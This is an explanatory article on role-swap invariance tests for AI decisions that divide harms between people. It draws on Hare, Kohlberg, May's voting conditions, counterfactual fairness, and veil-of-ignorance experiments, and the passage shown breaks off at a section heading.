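# Role-swap invariance tests for AI decisions that trade off harms between parties

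## What is a role-swap test, and what should stay the same?

A role-swap test checks whether a decision about who bears a harm depends on the situation or on the people in it. The tester runs a case, swaps the people's places, runs the case again and compares the two decisions. Moral philosophers have long used such swaps to check their own judgements, and voting theorists have a mathematical version. The test is now also used on AI systems that leave somebody worse off when they act for people.

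In a hypothetical case, an AI agent dispatching repair crews during a storm has one crew left for the night and two calls. Greta has a newborn and no heating, and Omar has a flood that will ruin $8,000 worth of stock by morning. Over many runs, the agent sends the crew to the house without heating 90% of the time. Few people would object to that. The tester then swaps the two names and changes nothing else, so that Omar has the newborn and no heating and Greta has the flood, and the agent sends the crew to the house without heating in 70% of runs.

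The figures are invented, but they show why one needs the second version. On its own, the 90% looks like concern for a newborn. The exchange reveals that part of it depended on Greta living there. The gap of 20 points is also easy to miss, because the cold house is the agent's usual choice both times. A tester who recorded only the most frequent decision would find no difference at all, and one who ran each version a single time would see the same decision twice in about two tries out of three. (How many runs it takes to tell such a gap from chance is a matter for the later section on running a test.)

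### Roles, identities and assignments

To say exactly what went wrong, we have to separate facts about roles from facts about identity. A *party* is a person or group whose interests the decision affects, here Greta and Omar. A *role* is a place in the situation, together with the facts that belong to it. For example, "the household with a newborn and no heating" is a role, and its facts include the indoor temperature and the distance from the depot. *Identity* is what stays with a party when it moves to another role, such as a name and whatever the name signals about sex, race or nationality. So when Omar takes Greta's place, he also takes on the newborn. The swap need not be realistic, since the tester is only writing a second case with the same facts and different names.

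Some facts don't clearly belong to either the person or the role. For example, if Omar has already had two power cuts this month, that history could stay with him or go with the house. People disagree about what belongs to a role, and a later section discusses this disagreement. The definition only requires the tester to decide which facts belong to the role before running the test.

An *assignment* matches each party with exactly one role. The harm in the example is waiting until morning without a crew. Write *h*(*r*, *a*) for the probability that role *r* bears the harm under assignment *a*. The agent's decisions have role-swap invariance if, for every role *r* and every two assignments *a* and *b*,

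*h*(*r*, *a*) = *h*(*r*, *b*).

Role-swap invariance means that each role has the same chance of bearing the harm, whoever occupies it. The definition uses probabilities because a language model can decide the same case differently between runs, so two single decisions may differ without any bias.

The repair-crew figures, turned round to show who waits, look like this:

| Assignment | Cold house waits | Flooded house waits | Greta waits | Omar waits |
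|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta cold, Omar flooded | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Omar cold, Greta flooded | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% |

For the agent to be invariant, each of the two columns for the houses should show the same number in both rows, and neither does. The numbers in the columns for the people should change. Had the agent been invariant at its first setting, the second row would have read 10%, 90%, 90%, 10%, with Greta and Omar trading chances just as they traded houses. Mathematicians call this equivariance, meaning that the output changes in step with the input.

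The two descriptions are equivalent. Let *a*(*p*) be the role that assignment *a* gives to party *p*. A party bears the harm exactly when its role does, so its probability of harm is *h*(*a*(*p*), *a*). Under invariance, this probability depends only on the role, so we can write it as *h*(*a*(*p*)). If a permutation σ gives each party *p* the role that σ(*p*) held before, the new probability for *p* is *h*(*a*(σ(*p*))), which is the probability σ(*p*) faced before. Conversely, if every party always inherits the probability of the party whose place it takes, then each role's probability of harm is the same whoever fills it.

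A tester would therefore be wrong to require Greta's own chances to stay the same. An agent that leaves Omar waiting in every run, wherever he lives, gives Greta the same result each time, yet it violates invariance as badly as any agent could.

The size of the violation is the largest gap that any role shows between any two assignments:

*D* = max |*h*(*r*, *a*) − *h*(*r*, *b*)|, taken over all roles *r* and all assignments *a* and *b*.

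*D* is zero when the agent is invariant and 100 points when, for some role, the harm depends entirely on who fills it. In the example it is 20 points. When there are two parties and exactly one of them bears the harm, *D* is also the gap between their harm rates, averaged over the roles. Averaged over both houses, Greta waits in 40% of runs and Omar in 60%, so Omar is 20 points more likely to wait under this agent.

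The number of possible role assignments grows quickly with the number of parties. For *n* parties it is *n*! (*n* times every smaller positive whole number), so two parties allow 2 assignments, three allow 6, and five allow 120. With three or more parties, swapping two at a time from a single starting assignment misses some of these. For three households, it covers four of the six assignments, including the starting one, and misses the two in which every household changes roles. An agent could in principle look invariant on those four and fail on the other two.

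The test doesn't determine which role should bear the harm. An agent has a gap of zero if it always heats the cold house, if it always rescues the stock and leaves the newborn in the cold, or if it tosses a coin.

### Hare's exchange of places

The clearest modern source of the test is the work of the philosopher R. M. Hare. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) held that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges that a person ought to do something must make the same judgement about anyone whose situation is alike in the relevant respects, or contradict themselves. He regarded this as a thesis of logic from which nothing substantially moral follows, and the test likewise does not identify the right answer.

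Lemasters sets out Hare's own example in *Hare on Universalizability*. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. B is inclined to say that he ought to have A locked up. But by saying "ought", he commits himself to a principle for anyone in his position, and C is in that position towards B. So B has to accept that C ought to have *him* locked up. If he cannot sincerely accept that, he must withdraw what he said about A.

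B might object that the two debts differ. Hare replied that even if no two real cases match in every respect, we can imagine one that does, with the roles reversed. B may then count as relevant only those properties that he is prepared to count "even when other people have them". Someone testing the repair agent can use the same rule to decide which facts are relevant. A dispatcher can cite the newborn, since a newborn in Omar's house would be just as cold, but "because it is Greta" no longer holds as a reason when the roles are reversed.

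Hare also thought we should ask B what he says, here and now and as himself, about the imagined case in which he is the debtor. If we ask what he *would* say if he were A, he can dismiss the answer as somebody else's opinion. A role-swap test follows Hare's approach because the same agent decides both versions. It also has an advantage over Hare's conversation with B, who had to imagine the reversed case and report on it honestly. The tester can write out the reversed case, give it to the agent as a new job and see where the agent sends the crew.

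Lemasters reports two objections that carry over to machines. One is Don Locke's, that the thesis is trivial because it amounts only to the claim that cases are alike unless they are different. This objection has some force. Greta and Omar *are* different people, and anyone determined to defend the 20 points can always call that difference relevant. Invariance has content only after someone has decided which facts may not count, and that decision can't be derived from the formula.

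Alasdair MacIntyre objected that Hare had mistaken the logic of one morality, the liberal kind in which everyone answers to the same standard, for the logic of all morality. In an example he borrowed from Sartre, a student in wartime France must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and he may choose one without holding that everyone in his place must do the same. MacIntyre also cited Captain Oates, who walked out into the snow to his death and did more than any duty required. These are good examples, but both concern what a man demands of himself. A dispatcher divides a harm between strangers, and most people already expect a single standard for everyone in that setting. MacIntyre's objection loses most of its force there, though it may regain some where an agent acts for one particular person.

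Hare conceded that consistency is compatible with horrible principles. His "fanatic" is a B who believes so firmly in prison for debtors that he would have himself imprisoned too. The agent that always rescues the stock is also consistent, so it will pass every role-swap test.

### Kohlberg's reversibility

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how moral reasoning develops from childhood on, made exchanging places part of the highest of his six stages. He thought this added something to Hare's view. Boyd's *The Character of Moral Development* quotes a passage in which Kohlberg lists universalizability as one part of the moral point of view and then adds reversibility, which he describes as "not quite the same".

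Kohlberg wanted an answer that people with conflicting claims could agree on after considering every side, whereas Hare required only that B be consistent with himself. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, he can't afford the druggist's price for the drug she needs, and he wonders whether to steal it. As Crain (1985) explains the method in *Theories of Development*, Heinz, his wife and the druggist should each take the roles of the other two. To do this impartially, they can reason behind a "veil of ignorance", as if none of them knew which role would be theirs (a later section covers experiments with this device).

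A role-swap test borrows the idea of moving people between roles but doesn't require them to agree to the decision. It checks only whether the agent makes the family in the cold house wait equally often whoever that family is, not whether the family could accept waiting. In this respect the test is closer to Hare than to Kohlberg, and therefore weaker, because a decision can pass even if nobody in the losing role would ever accept it.

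Reversibility also leaves open whether a person who takes another's place keeps their own wants or takes on the other person's. A written test has to specify which, because testers who choose differently are running different tests. Suppose the case file notes that the householder with the flood is not much bothered about the stock. If that note stays with the house, the swap changes only the names. If it moves with Omar, the flooded house is a less urgent call when he lives there, so the decision may properly change after the swap.

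Kohlberg's programme eventually stopped treating the sixth stage as an empirical finding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, further research and a reanalysis of the older data left too little reliable evidence for it, and critics had meanwhile accused Kohlberg of building a Kantian preference into his measure of progress. This matters for the claim that mature people naturally reason by exchanging places, but it doesn't affect whether exchanging places is a good standard for a dispatcher.

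### Anonymity in voting

The mathematical form of the idea is older than both the book and the stage. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, looked for the conditions that single out majority rule in a vote between two options. One of them is anonymity, which May noted is more usually called "equality": if voters trade ballots among themselves, the result does not change. This is role-swap invariance for elections, with the ballot as the role and the voter's name as the identity.

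He also needed two other conditions, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Neutrality means that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Positive responsiveness means, roughly, that added support never hurts an option and is enough to break a tie. Majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions. Neutrality is the voting counterpart of the equivariance in the repair-crew table, except that the options change places instead of the people.

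*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) restates May's condition in terms of roles and assignments, much as above, and shows that a voting rule is anonymous in May's sense if and only if every assignment of voters to roles produces the same rule. One of its examples is a hiring committee in which the chair decides alone unless indifferent. This rule fails May's condition, even though the privilege belongs to the office of chair and not to any particular professor. If Alex is in the chair and votes yes, while Bailey, an ordinary member, votes no, the committee's answer is yes. If they swap roles but keep their own votes, the answer changes to no. If they swap both roles and votes, the answer is still yes.

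The same committee therefore passes or fails depending on what the swap moves. If the role includes the office as well as the vote, the rule is invariant even though one office has all the power. The repair case uses this permissive kind of role-swap invariance. It allows the cold house to have a strong claim and the flooded house a weak one, and rules out only claims that change depending on who lives there.

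Bartholdi and colleagues had a second reason for revisiting May, which matters when there are more than two parties. For example, suppose nine voters are divided into three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 want policy A, voters 6 to 9 want policy B, and A wins by carrying two counties. If voters 5 and 9 trade ballots, B wins. This violates May's condition, but the rule itself gives no voter a better position than any other. Bartholdi and colleagues capture this with a weaker requirement: for any two voters, *some* rearrangement of the whole electorate puts the first in the second's place and leaves every possible result unchanged.

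A failed test is therefore not necessarily a sign of favouritism. With five households, for example, a rearrangement may separate a grandmother from the neighbour who looks after her. If the case file describes the care as an arrangement between these two particular women, the rearrangement changes the facts as well as the names, and the decision may change for that reason. The tester can either make the care relationship part of the roles, so that whoever lives in those two houses has it, or use only rearrangements that keep the two women together.

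### A test without an answer key

Most evaluations of AI systems need somebody to specify the correct output. That is feasible for a sum or a computer program. Most people would also agree when weighing a newborn's cold night against $8,000 of stock. But if the newborn were a healthy adult, or the stock were somebody's uninsured livelihood, a panel of judges would split. The evaluator would then have to either discard the case, which removes the hard conflicts from the test, or impose one side's view.

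A swap test compares the system's decisions on a case before and after the parties are swapped, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how often the crew should go to the cold house. The evaluator only has to accept that the rate should not depend on whether Greta or Omar lives there. People can agree on this much more easily, even if they disagree about how to weigh the newborn against the stock. The second version of each case also takes almost no effort to write.

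Zhou, Guo and colleagues made a similar argument in their 2024 paper, *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*. They gave twelve language models, all since superseded, about 1,400 moral questions with two possible actions each. One action was plainly better in about half of the questions. The rest were ambiguous, but they argued that a model should ideally show a stable preference on those too. The models' average consistency was 84.8% on the clear questions and 60.7% on the ambiguous ones. If that pattern holds more widely, models are least consistent in conflicts that have no clear right answer.

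Zhou and colleagues, however, swapped the order and letter labels of the two options, not the people in the story, so the inconsistency they measured came largely from biases such as a preference for the first option or the letter B. A role-swap test has to hold the order and labels fixed, or vary them separately, before a gap can be attributed to Greta and Omar trading places. The test also differs from counterfactual fairness, a machine learning standard explained in the next section, which changes a protected attribute of one person instead of swapping two people.

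Because the test has no answer key, the 20-point gap shows that the agent treats Greta and Omar differently, but not which figure is wrong. Perhaps 90% is right and Omar's newborn gets too little help, or perhaps the agent sends the crew too often when Greta calls. A developer could close the gap by retraining the agent to send the crew to the cold house in 70% of runs, whoever lives there, but more newborns would then spend the night without heating.

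## How does role swapping relate to counterfactual fairness?

Counterfactual fairness, unlike a role-swap test, concerns one person at a time, and a system can pass one test and fail the other. A decision about Omar is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had he belonged to another race or sex, with whatever differences in schooling, income or address that would have caused. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formally defined the idea.

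### Changing one person's attribute

Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict what each driver's accidents will cost. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In their notation, *A* is the protected attribute (race), *X* is the other recorded information (the taste for red cars) and *Y* is the outcome to predict (accident costs). *U* is a latent variable, an unrecorded factor that influences the recorded data (aggressiveness). *Ŷ* is the insurer's prediction of *Y*.

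In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. The graph here is *A* → *X* ← *U* → *Y*, so race does not affect accidents. Each variable with causes also has an equation that gives its value in terms of them. For illustration, let *X* = 2*A* + *U* and *Y* = *U*, with *A* = 1 for the race that likes red cars and *A* = 0 for everyone else.

We can work out what would have been true of a driver with *A* = 1 and *X* = 5 if that driver's race had been different in three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the latent variable *U* from the records, which gives *U* = 3. The second, action, is to set *A* to 0. The third, prediction, is to recalculate everything that depends on *A*, so the driver's preference for red, *X*, drops to 3, while the driver's aggressiveness, *U*, stays the same.

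Write *Ŷ*(*a*′, *U*) for the prediction that a person would receive if the attribute were *a*′ and the latent variables stayed as they are. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with records *x* and attribute *a*, every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a*′,

*P*(*Ŷ*(*a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*(*a*′, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*).

An insurer that deletes race from the data and fits a straight line to *X* alone does not satisfy this. If the two races are equally common and *U* has a variance of 4, the line has a slope of 0.8, so the driver's predicted cost falls by 1.6 when race changes and *X* drops by 2. To be fair in this case, the insurer has to use race. Fitting the line to both *X* and *A* gives *Ŷ* = *X* − 2*A*, which is 3 both before and after the change. Subtracting 2*A* removes the part of the taste for red that comes from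 race and leaves only aggressiveness.

Kusner and colleagues also proved that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute, meaning variables that can't be reached from *A* by following the arrows. The third step recalculates only the descendants of *A*, so all other variables, and any prediction based only on them, stay the same. Latent variables such as aggressiveness usually qualify. The converse doesn't hold, since *X* − 2*A* uses a descendant of race and is fair only because the two effects of race cancel.

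Their main demonstration used survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected all the grades and scores, so the data contained no non-descendants of race and sex that they could use as inputs. They therefore built one predictor on a latent variable, the student's "knowledge", which they took to be independent of race and sex. For another, they predicted each student's earlier grades and LSAT score from race and sex, and used only the differences between the actual and predicted values.

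| Predictor | Error (lower is better) | Counterfactually fair? | Same prediction if only the race label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 0.873 | No | No |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 | No | Yes |
| Latent knowledge | 0.929 | Yes, if the graph is right | No |
| Beat or missed the prediction | 0.918 | Yes, if the graph is right | No |

Counterfactually fair prediction was 5 or 6% less accurate than prediction using all the data. When Kusner and colleagues simulated the same students with a different race, both ordinary predictors changed their output. Changing sex made little difference, because sex barely affected grades or scores in the fitted model.

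However, the simulation assumed that their causal model was correct, and they concede that the equations in such a model are generally unfalsifiable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. A role-swap test needs no causal graph, which is a large practical advantage for an evaluator.

### Opposite verdicts

The last column of the table shows the expected result of swapping labels. The predictor without race and sex passes because changing the race label can't change its prediction, although it fails counterfactual fairness. The two counterfactually fair predictors take race into account when they use a grade, so their predictions for the same grade change with the race label.

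Two people of different races with identical records differ in their latent variables. In the insurance example, *X* = 5 implies *U* = 3 for a driver with *A* = 1 and *U* = 5 for a driver with *A* = 0. A tester who changes the label and holds the record fixed is therefore comparing a moderately aggressive driver with a very aggressive one, and a fair insurer should charge those two drivers different prices.

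The same conflict arises between two parties. Suppose Greta's and Omar's houses are equally cold, and the utility breaks ties by sending the crew to the customer with the higher payment score. Omar's score is 60 and Greta's is 65. Employers underpay people in Omar's group, which leads to late payments and lowers each member's score by 10 points. The utility could use a rule that compares the raw scores, or an adjusted rule that first adds the 10 points back for members of Omar's group.

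| Case | Raw rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded: Omar 60, Greta 65 | Omar waits (60 against 65) | Greta waits (65 against 70) |
| Omar had belonged to Greta's group: Omar 70, Greta 65 | Greta waits (65 against 70) | Greta waits (65 against 70) |
| Names swapped: Greta 60, Omar 65 | Greta waits (60 against 65) | Greta waits (60 against 75) |

The raw rule fails counterfactual fairness because Omar would have got the crew if he had belonged to the other group. It passes the role-swap test because the household with 60 points waits no matter who lives there. The adjusted rule is counterfactually fair because it gives the same result whichever group either of them belongs to. But it makes the household with 65 points wait in the recorded case and the household with 60 points wait after the swap, which is a gap of 100 points.

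Which verdict to trust depends on what the tester counts as part of the role. The swap treated the payment score as a fact about the household, so the effect of underpayment stayed with the household when Omar moved. If the tester instead defines the roles by underlying reliability (70 and 65) and lets each score depend on the occupant's pay, the verdicts reverse and agree with counterfactual fairness. But the tester then has to know that underpayment lowers a score by 10 points, which requires a causal model after all.

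Kusner and colleagues describe a less strict version of counterfactual fairness, in which the analyst marks some effects of the protected attribute as acceptable and lets the predictor use them. If the analyst accepts every effect of race that runs through the recorded facts and forbids only its direct use, the test is very close to swapping names.

The two tests also differ in how many people they change. Moving Omar into Greta's group leaves two members of her group and none of his, whereas a swap keeps one of each. Because a swap changes both people, it is more sensitive to a simple handicap. If an agent subtracts 5 points from anyone in Omar's group, relabelling Omar alone shifts the comparison between the houses by 5 points. Swapping the names shifts it by 10, because the handicap moves from one house to the other. But a swap can't detect whether an agent treats pairs from the same group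 differently from mixed pairs. An agent might send the crew to a cold house rather than a flooded one in 90% of runs when both names come from the same group, and in 70% when they don't. The rate for Greta and Omar would then be 70% both before and after the swap, so the test would show no gap.

Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, borrow a distinction from political philosophy between comparative justice, which determines what a person is due by considering what others can claim, and non-comparative justice, which considers only that person's own relevant qualities. The definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't mention a second person. When there is one crew and two cold houses, one household's claim has to give way to the other's, so a comparative test suits the problem better.

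### Changing the words in a text

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, do without latent variables and change only words. They studied classifiers that estimate how likely an online comment is to be toxic. One of these gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their standard, counterfactual token fairness, requires that

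|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

for every text *x* and every text *x*′ that results from exchanging two identity words on a chosen list, where *f* is the classifier's score and ε is the difference one is willing to tolerate. If a comment contains both words, each takes the other's place, which makes the exchange a small role swap.

Some pairs ought to get different scores, such as "That's so gay", which is a common insult online, and "That's so straight", which is not. Garg and colleagues call these pairs asymmetric and exempt them, because forcing equal scores could harm the more vulnerable group. They had no complete list of such pairs, so they concentrated their measurements on comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, where they expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer.

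The average gap on those comments was 0.140. One remedy, "blindness", replaced every listed identity word with the same placeholder. This brought the gap to zero, but the classifier then wrongly gave both the sentence about gay people and the one about straight people a 61% chance of being toxic. A better remedy penalised the classifier during training for scoring the paired texts differently. At its strongest setting, both sentences scored 14%, the average gap fell to 0.002, and overall performance hardly changed.

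That penalty also removed differences the classifier should have kept. Among toxic comments with identity words, the retrained classifier missed 83 that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments didn't prevent the problem, because the classifier had learned to treat the identity words as near-synonyms in toxic comments too. These were small networks from 2018, and a modern language model may be much better at telling the contexts apart. Somebody still has to decide which pairs to exempt, and a later section discusses which facts about a person may rightly change a decision.

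### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Role-swap tests and counterfactual fairness tests both seem to assume that one can alter a person's race or sex separately from the rest of the case. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that there is no such separate thing to alter. Her title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and a New York bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or ID. She accepts that researchers can stage comparisons like this one and regards them as valuable, but she objects to the claim that they isolate the effect of race.

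In her view, race is a system of social meanings that slavery, segregation and other practices built up over centuries, and those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person. Suppose a researcher gives a Black and a white job applicant the same high-school diploma. Segregation and neglect have made schools in Black neighbourhoods worse on average, so an employer may take the two diplomas to mean different things. The researcher could name a mostly white school or an integrated one, or add a test score, but each of these sends its own signal, so there is no neutral way to make the applicants equal.

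Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a similar argument against causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* The graphs are modular, so changing one causal link is assumed to leave the others as they were. The paper's main case is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Kusner and colleagues consider such a gap acceptable if the choice of department is seen as the applicant's own. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that part of what sex *is*, as a social category, is that more men apply to study mathematics and that people associate mathematics with men, so the choice isn't a separate effect of sex.

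They compare this with religion. Belief in papal infallibility neither causes Catholicism nor results from it, but is part of what makes it the religion it is. If we remove that belief and Sunday Mass, then measure the effect of being Catholic, we are measuring the effect of something else. Similarly, they argue, knowing how women would fare if they applied to mathematics as often as men doesn't necessarily tell us whether admissions discriminate in the actual world.

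This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires working out what Omar's whole record would look like if his race had been different. Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be feasible, even though nobody could make them all together. This answers the objection that race is impossible to manipulate, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the category itself changes when its parts do.

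Swapping names involves a much weaker claim because, as Garg and colleagues noted, it edits words and not people. Weinberger (2023) develops this point into a general reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. His leading example is a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under typically Black or typically white names. They changed a *signal* of race, setting it to what it would plausibly have been for an applicant of the other race. Employers had to recognize the signal, so the economists dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American but which survey respondents didn't perceive that way. Weinberger compares this with listing an original artwork as a forgery to see what buyers offer, which is possible even though nobody can turn a forgery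 into an original.

Kohler-Hausmann had considered an earlier reply of this type, which replaces race with the decision-maker's *perception* of race. She answered that people don't see a neutral candidate and then add a race, so perceived race is as hard to isolate as race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) add that researchers commonly equate an effect of perceived race with discrimination, which matters a great deal if their studies can decide a claim in court. According to *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), some critics of the causal approach reject it as a means of detecting discrimination, while others hold that one can't study the effects of race without making moral judgements. The second position fits a swap test, which already rests on a moral judgement about names.

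Weinberger grants that the choice of comparison can be a moral question. If an employer fires a man for being married to a man, one can compare him with a woman married to a man, which suggests discrimination by sex, or with a woman married to a woman, which doesn't. A role-swap tester has to make the same kind of choice and can't derive the answer from a causal graph. Suppose Omar and his husband live in the cold house, and Greta and her husband live in the flooded one. If "has a husband" belongs to the role, the swap moves the same-sex couple to the flooded house. If "is in a same-sex marriage" belongs to the role, the swapped version has Greta living in the cold house with a wife.

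In another example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the particular wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect how people fare anywhere else. A swap test would give this officer the same score as one who rejects people for their sex. The size of a gap therefore can't show how much it matters, and a tester also needs to know how society treats the groups.

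A more detailed case file can reduce the diploma problem. If the file mentions only "a cold house", an agent may use the name to guess the occupants' savings or whether they have relatives nearby. Stating the indoor temperature, the newborn's age and the lack of anywhere else to go leaves less to guess. These details won't remove every association with the name, but they leave the agent little justification for considering it.

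### Behaviour and intention

Even a large, repeatable gap doesn't establish that an agent *intends* to treat Omar's group worse. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observed behaviour can never establish this, at least in one precise sense of "intends". They assume that the agent chooses as if it had an internal causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer watches the agent. They apply Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness inside that model.

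Let *Y* be the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a decision *d* in context *c*, concerning people whose attribute is *z*₀, the counterfactual fairness gap is

Υ(*d*, *c*) = *E*[*Y* if the attribute had been *z*₁ | *z*₀, *c*] − *E*[*Y* | *z*₀, *c*],

with both averages taken after decision *d*. The agent intends to be fair, in this sense, if the gap is zero for every decision in every context. Write *m* for the second average, which the observer can measure. The theorem is that

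−*m* ≤ Υ(*d*, *c*) ≤ 1 − *m*,

and that some internal model consistent with all the observations reaches each end of this range. The explanation is simple. The first average concerns people as they would have been with another attribute, which nobody observes, so it could lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

If *m* is 0.7, for example, the gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the agent intends to be unfair. It is also always one unit wide, so the observer can't conclude that the agent is close to fair.

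The theorem doesn't undermine the role-swap test, because the test measures decisions, not beliefs. We can directly observe the 20-point gap between Greta and Omar, but not the reason for it. The agent might expect repairs at Omar's address to go badly, or it might have absorbed an association with his name from its training text, and either would produce the same 90% and 70%.

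## What do veil-of-ignorance experiments show about impartial choices?

People behind a veil of ignorance can't arrange a choice to suit themselves, because they don't know which role will be theirs. Researchers have put several thousand people in roughly that position, and it made them less inclined to favour their own side. But in some experiments people moved towards the greatest total benefit, and in others towards helping whoever was worst off. A role-swap test can't show which choice is better, because both policies pass it.

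### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being each person affected. If this chooser wants the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, the best option is the one with the highest average utility for the group. Harsanyi's veil therefore leads to utilitarianism, as Neuman notes in *Justice After Identity* (2026).

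The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for a whole society without knowing the probability of ending up in any position. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties, then settle everything else by choosing the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Kariv and Zame, 2009) traces the whole disagreement between Rawls and John Harsanyi to how they treat uncertainty.

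Adding a third household, Ines's, to the storm example shows the difference in numbers. The crew can either make full repairs at two of the three houses or temporary fixes at all three. The table gives the hours each house would spend without heating.

| Plan | Hill house | Mill house | Lake house | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repairs at two houses | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Temporary fixes at all three | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

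If every hour counts the same, Harsanyi's chooser picks the full repairs, with an average of 4 hours. Maximin picks the temporary fixes, because nobody then waits longer than 6. (Rawls meant his rule for a society's institutions and not for repair crews, so the example only borrows it.)

An equal chance of each role amounts to averaging over every way of placing the people in the houses. Under full repairs, the six assignments give these hours:

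| Who lives in the hill, mill and lake houses | Greta | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta, Omar, Ines | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Greta, Ines, Omar | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Omar, Greta, Ines | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Ines, Greta, Omar | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Omar, Ines, Greta | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Ines, Omar, Greta | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each person lives in each house in two of the six rows, so everyone's average is the plan's average. The same holds for any number of people. Write *c*(*r*) for the harm at role *r*, and *a*(*p*) as before for the role that assignment *a* gives to party *p*. With *n* parties, *p* occupies any given role in (*n* − 1)! of the *n*! assignments, so

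(1/*n*!) Σ *c*(*a*(*p*)) = ((*n* − 1)!/*n*!) Σ *c*(*r*) = (1/*n*) Σ *c*(*r*),

where the first sum runs over all assignments and the other two over all roles. The last expression is the expected harm for somebody with an equal chance of each role.

The average rule and maximin are both invariant because they depend only on the three numbers in each plan's row. Moving Greta from the hill house to the lake house changes neither row, so each rule gives the same plan under all six assignments. The gap is therefore zero for both, although they give different plans. The same proof covers any rule that depends only on the harms attached to the roles, even a cruel one. A coin toss also passes, which matters in practice because the language models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) mostly chose at random which of two patients should get a kidney, while most people did not.

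The two rules are closer than the example suggests. Ten hours of cold may be much more than twice as bad as five. If the harm grows with the square of the hours, the total harm is 100 + 0 + 4 = 104 with full repairs and 36 + 25 + 16 = 77 with temporary fixes, so Harsanyi's chooser also switches to the temporary fixes. The rules disagree mainly in extreme cases. Suppose full repairs left the hill house cold for 6 hours and ten minutes and kept the other two warm all night. Maximin would still choose 6, 5 and 4 hours, to spare one household ten minutes. To defend this choice, a follower of Rawls must reject continuity, an assumption that most decision theorists accept. Continuity holds that a small enough risk of something worse is worth taking for a chance of something better.

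### What groups of students agreed on

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran veil-of-ignorance experiments in the laboratory and described the results in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) describe the design in order to repeat it with AI agents. The original participants were 34 groups of five university students from Poland, Canada and the United States. Each student first studied four principles for distributing income: raise the lowest income as far as possible, raise the average, raise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or raise the average within a limit on inequality.

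In four practice rounds, students picked a principle, drew one of five income classes at random and received a dollar for every $10,000 of that class's income. They also saw what they would have earned under the other principles. Each group then talked for at least five minutes and tried to agree unanimously on one principle that would determine everyone's pay at higher stakes. They didn't know which incomes would be possible. A secret ballot confirmed any agreement. If they failed to agree, a random draw decided their pay.

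Of the 34 groups, 23 chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, two chose the limit on inequality, and seven reached no agreement. One group chose maximin and one chose the plain average, the principles the two philosophers defended. The highest average with a guaranteed minimum is also invariant to role swaps. For example, without considering who lives in which house, a utility could rule out any plan that leaves a house cold for more than eight hours, then choose the remaining plan with the lowest average time without heat.

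The study shows what people settle on behind the veil, but not how much the veil changed their choices, because there was no control group that chose without it.

### Saving the greater number

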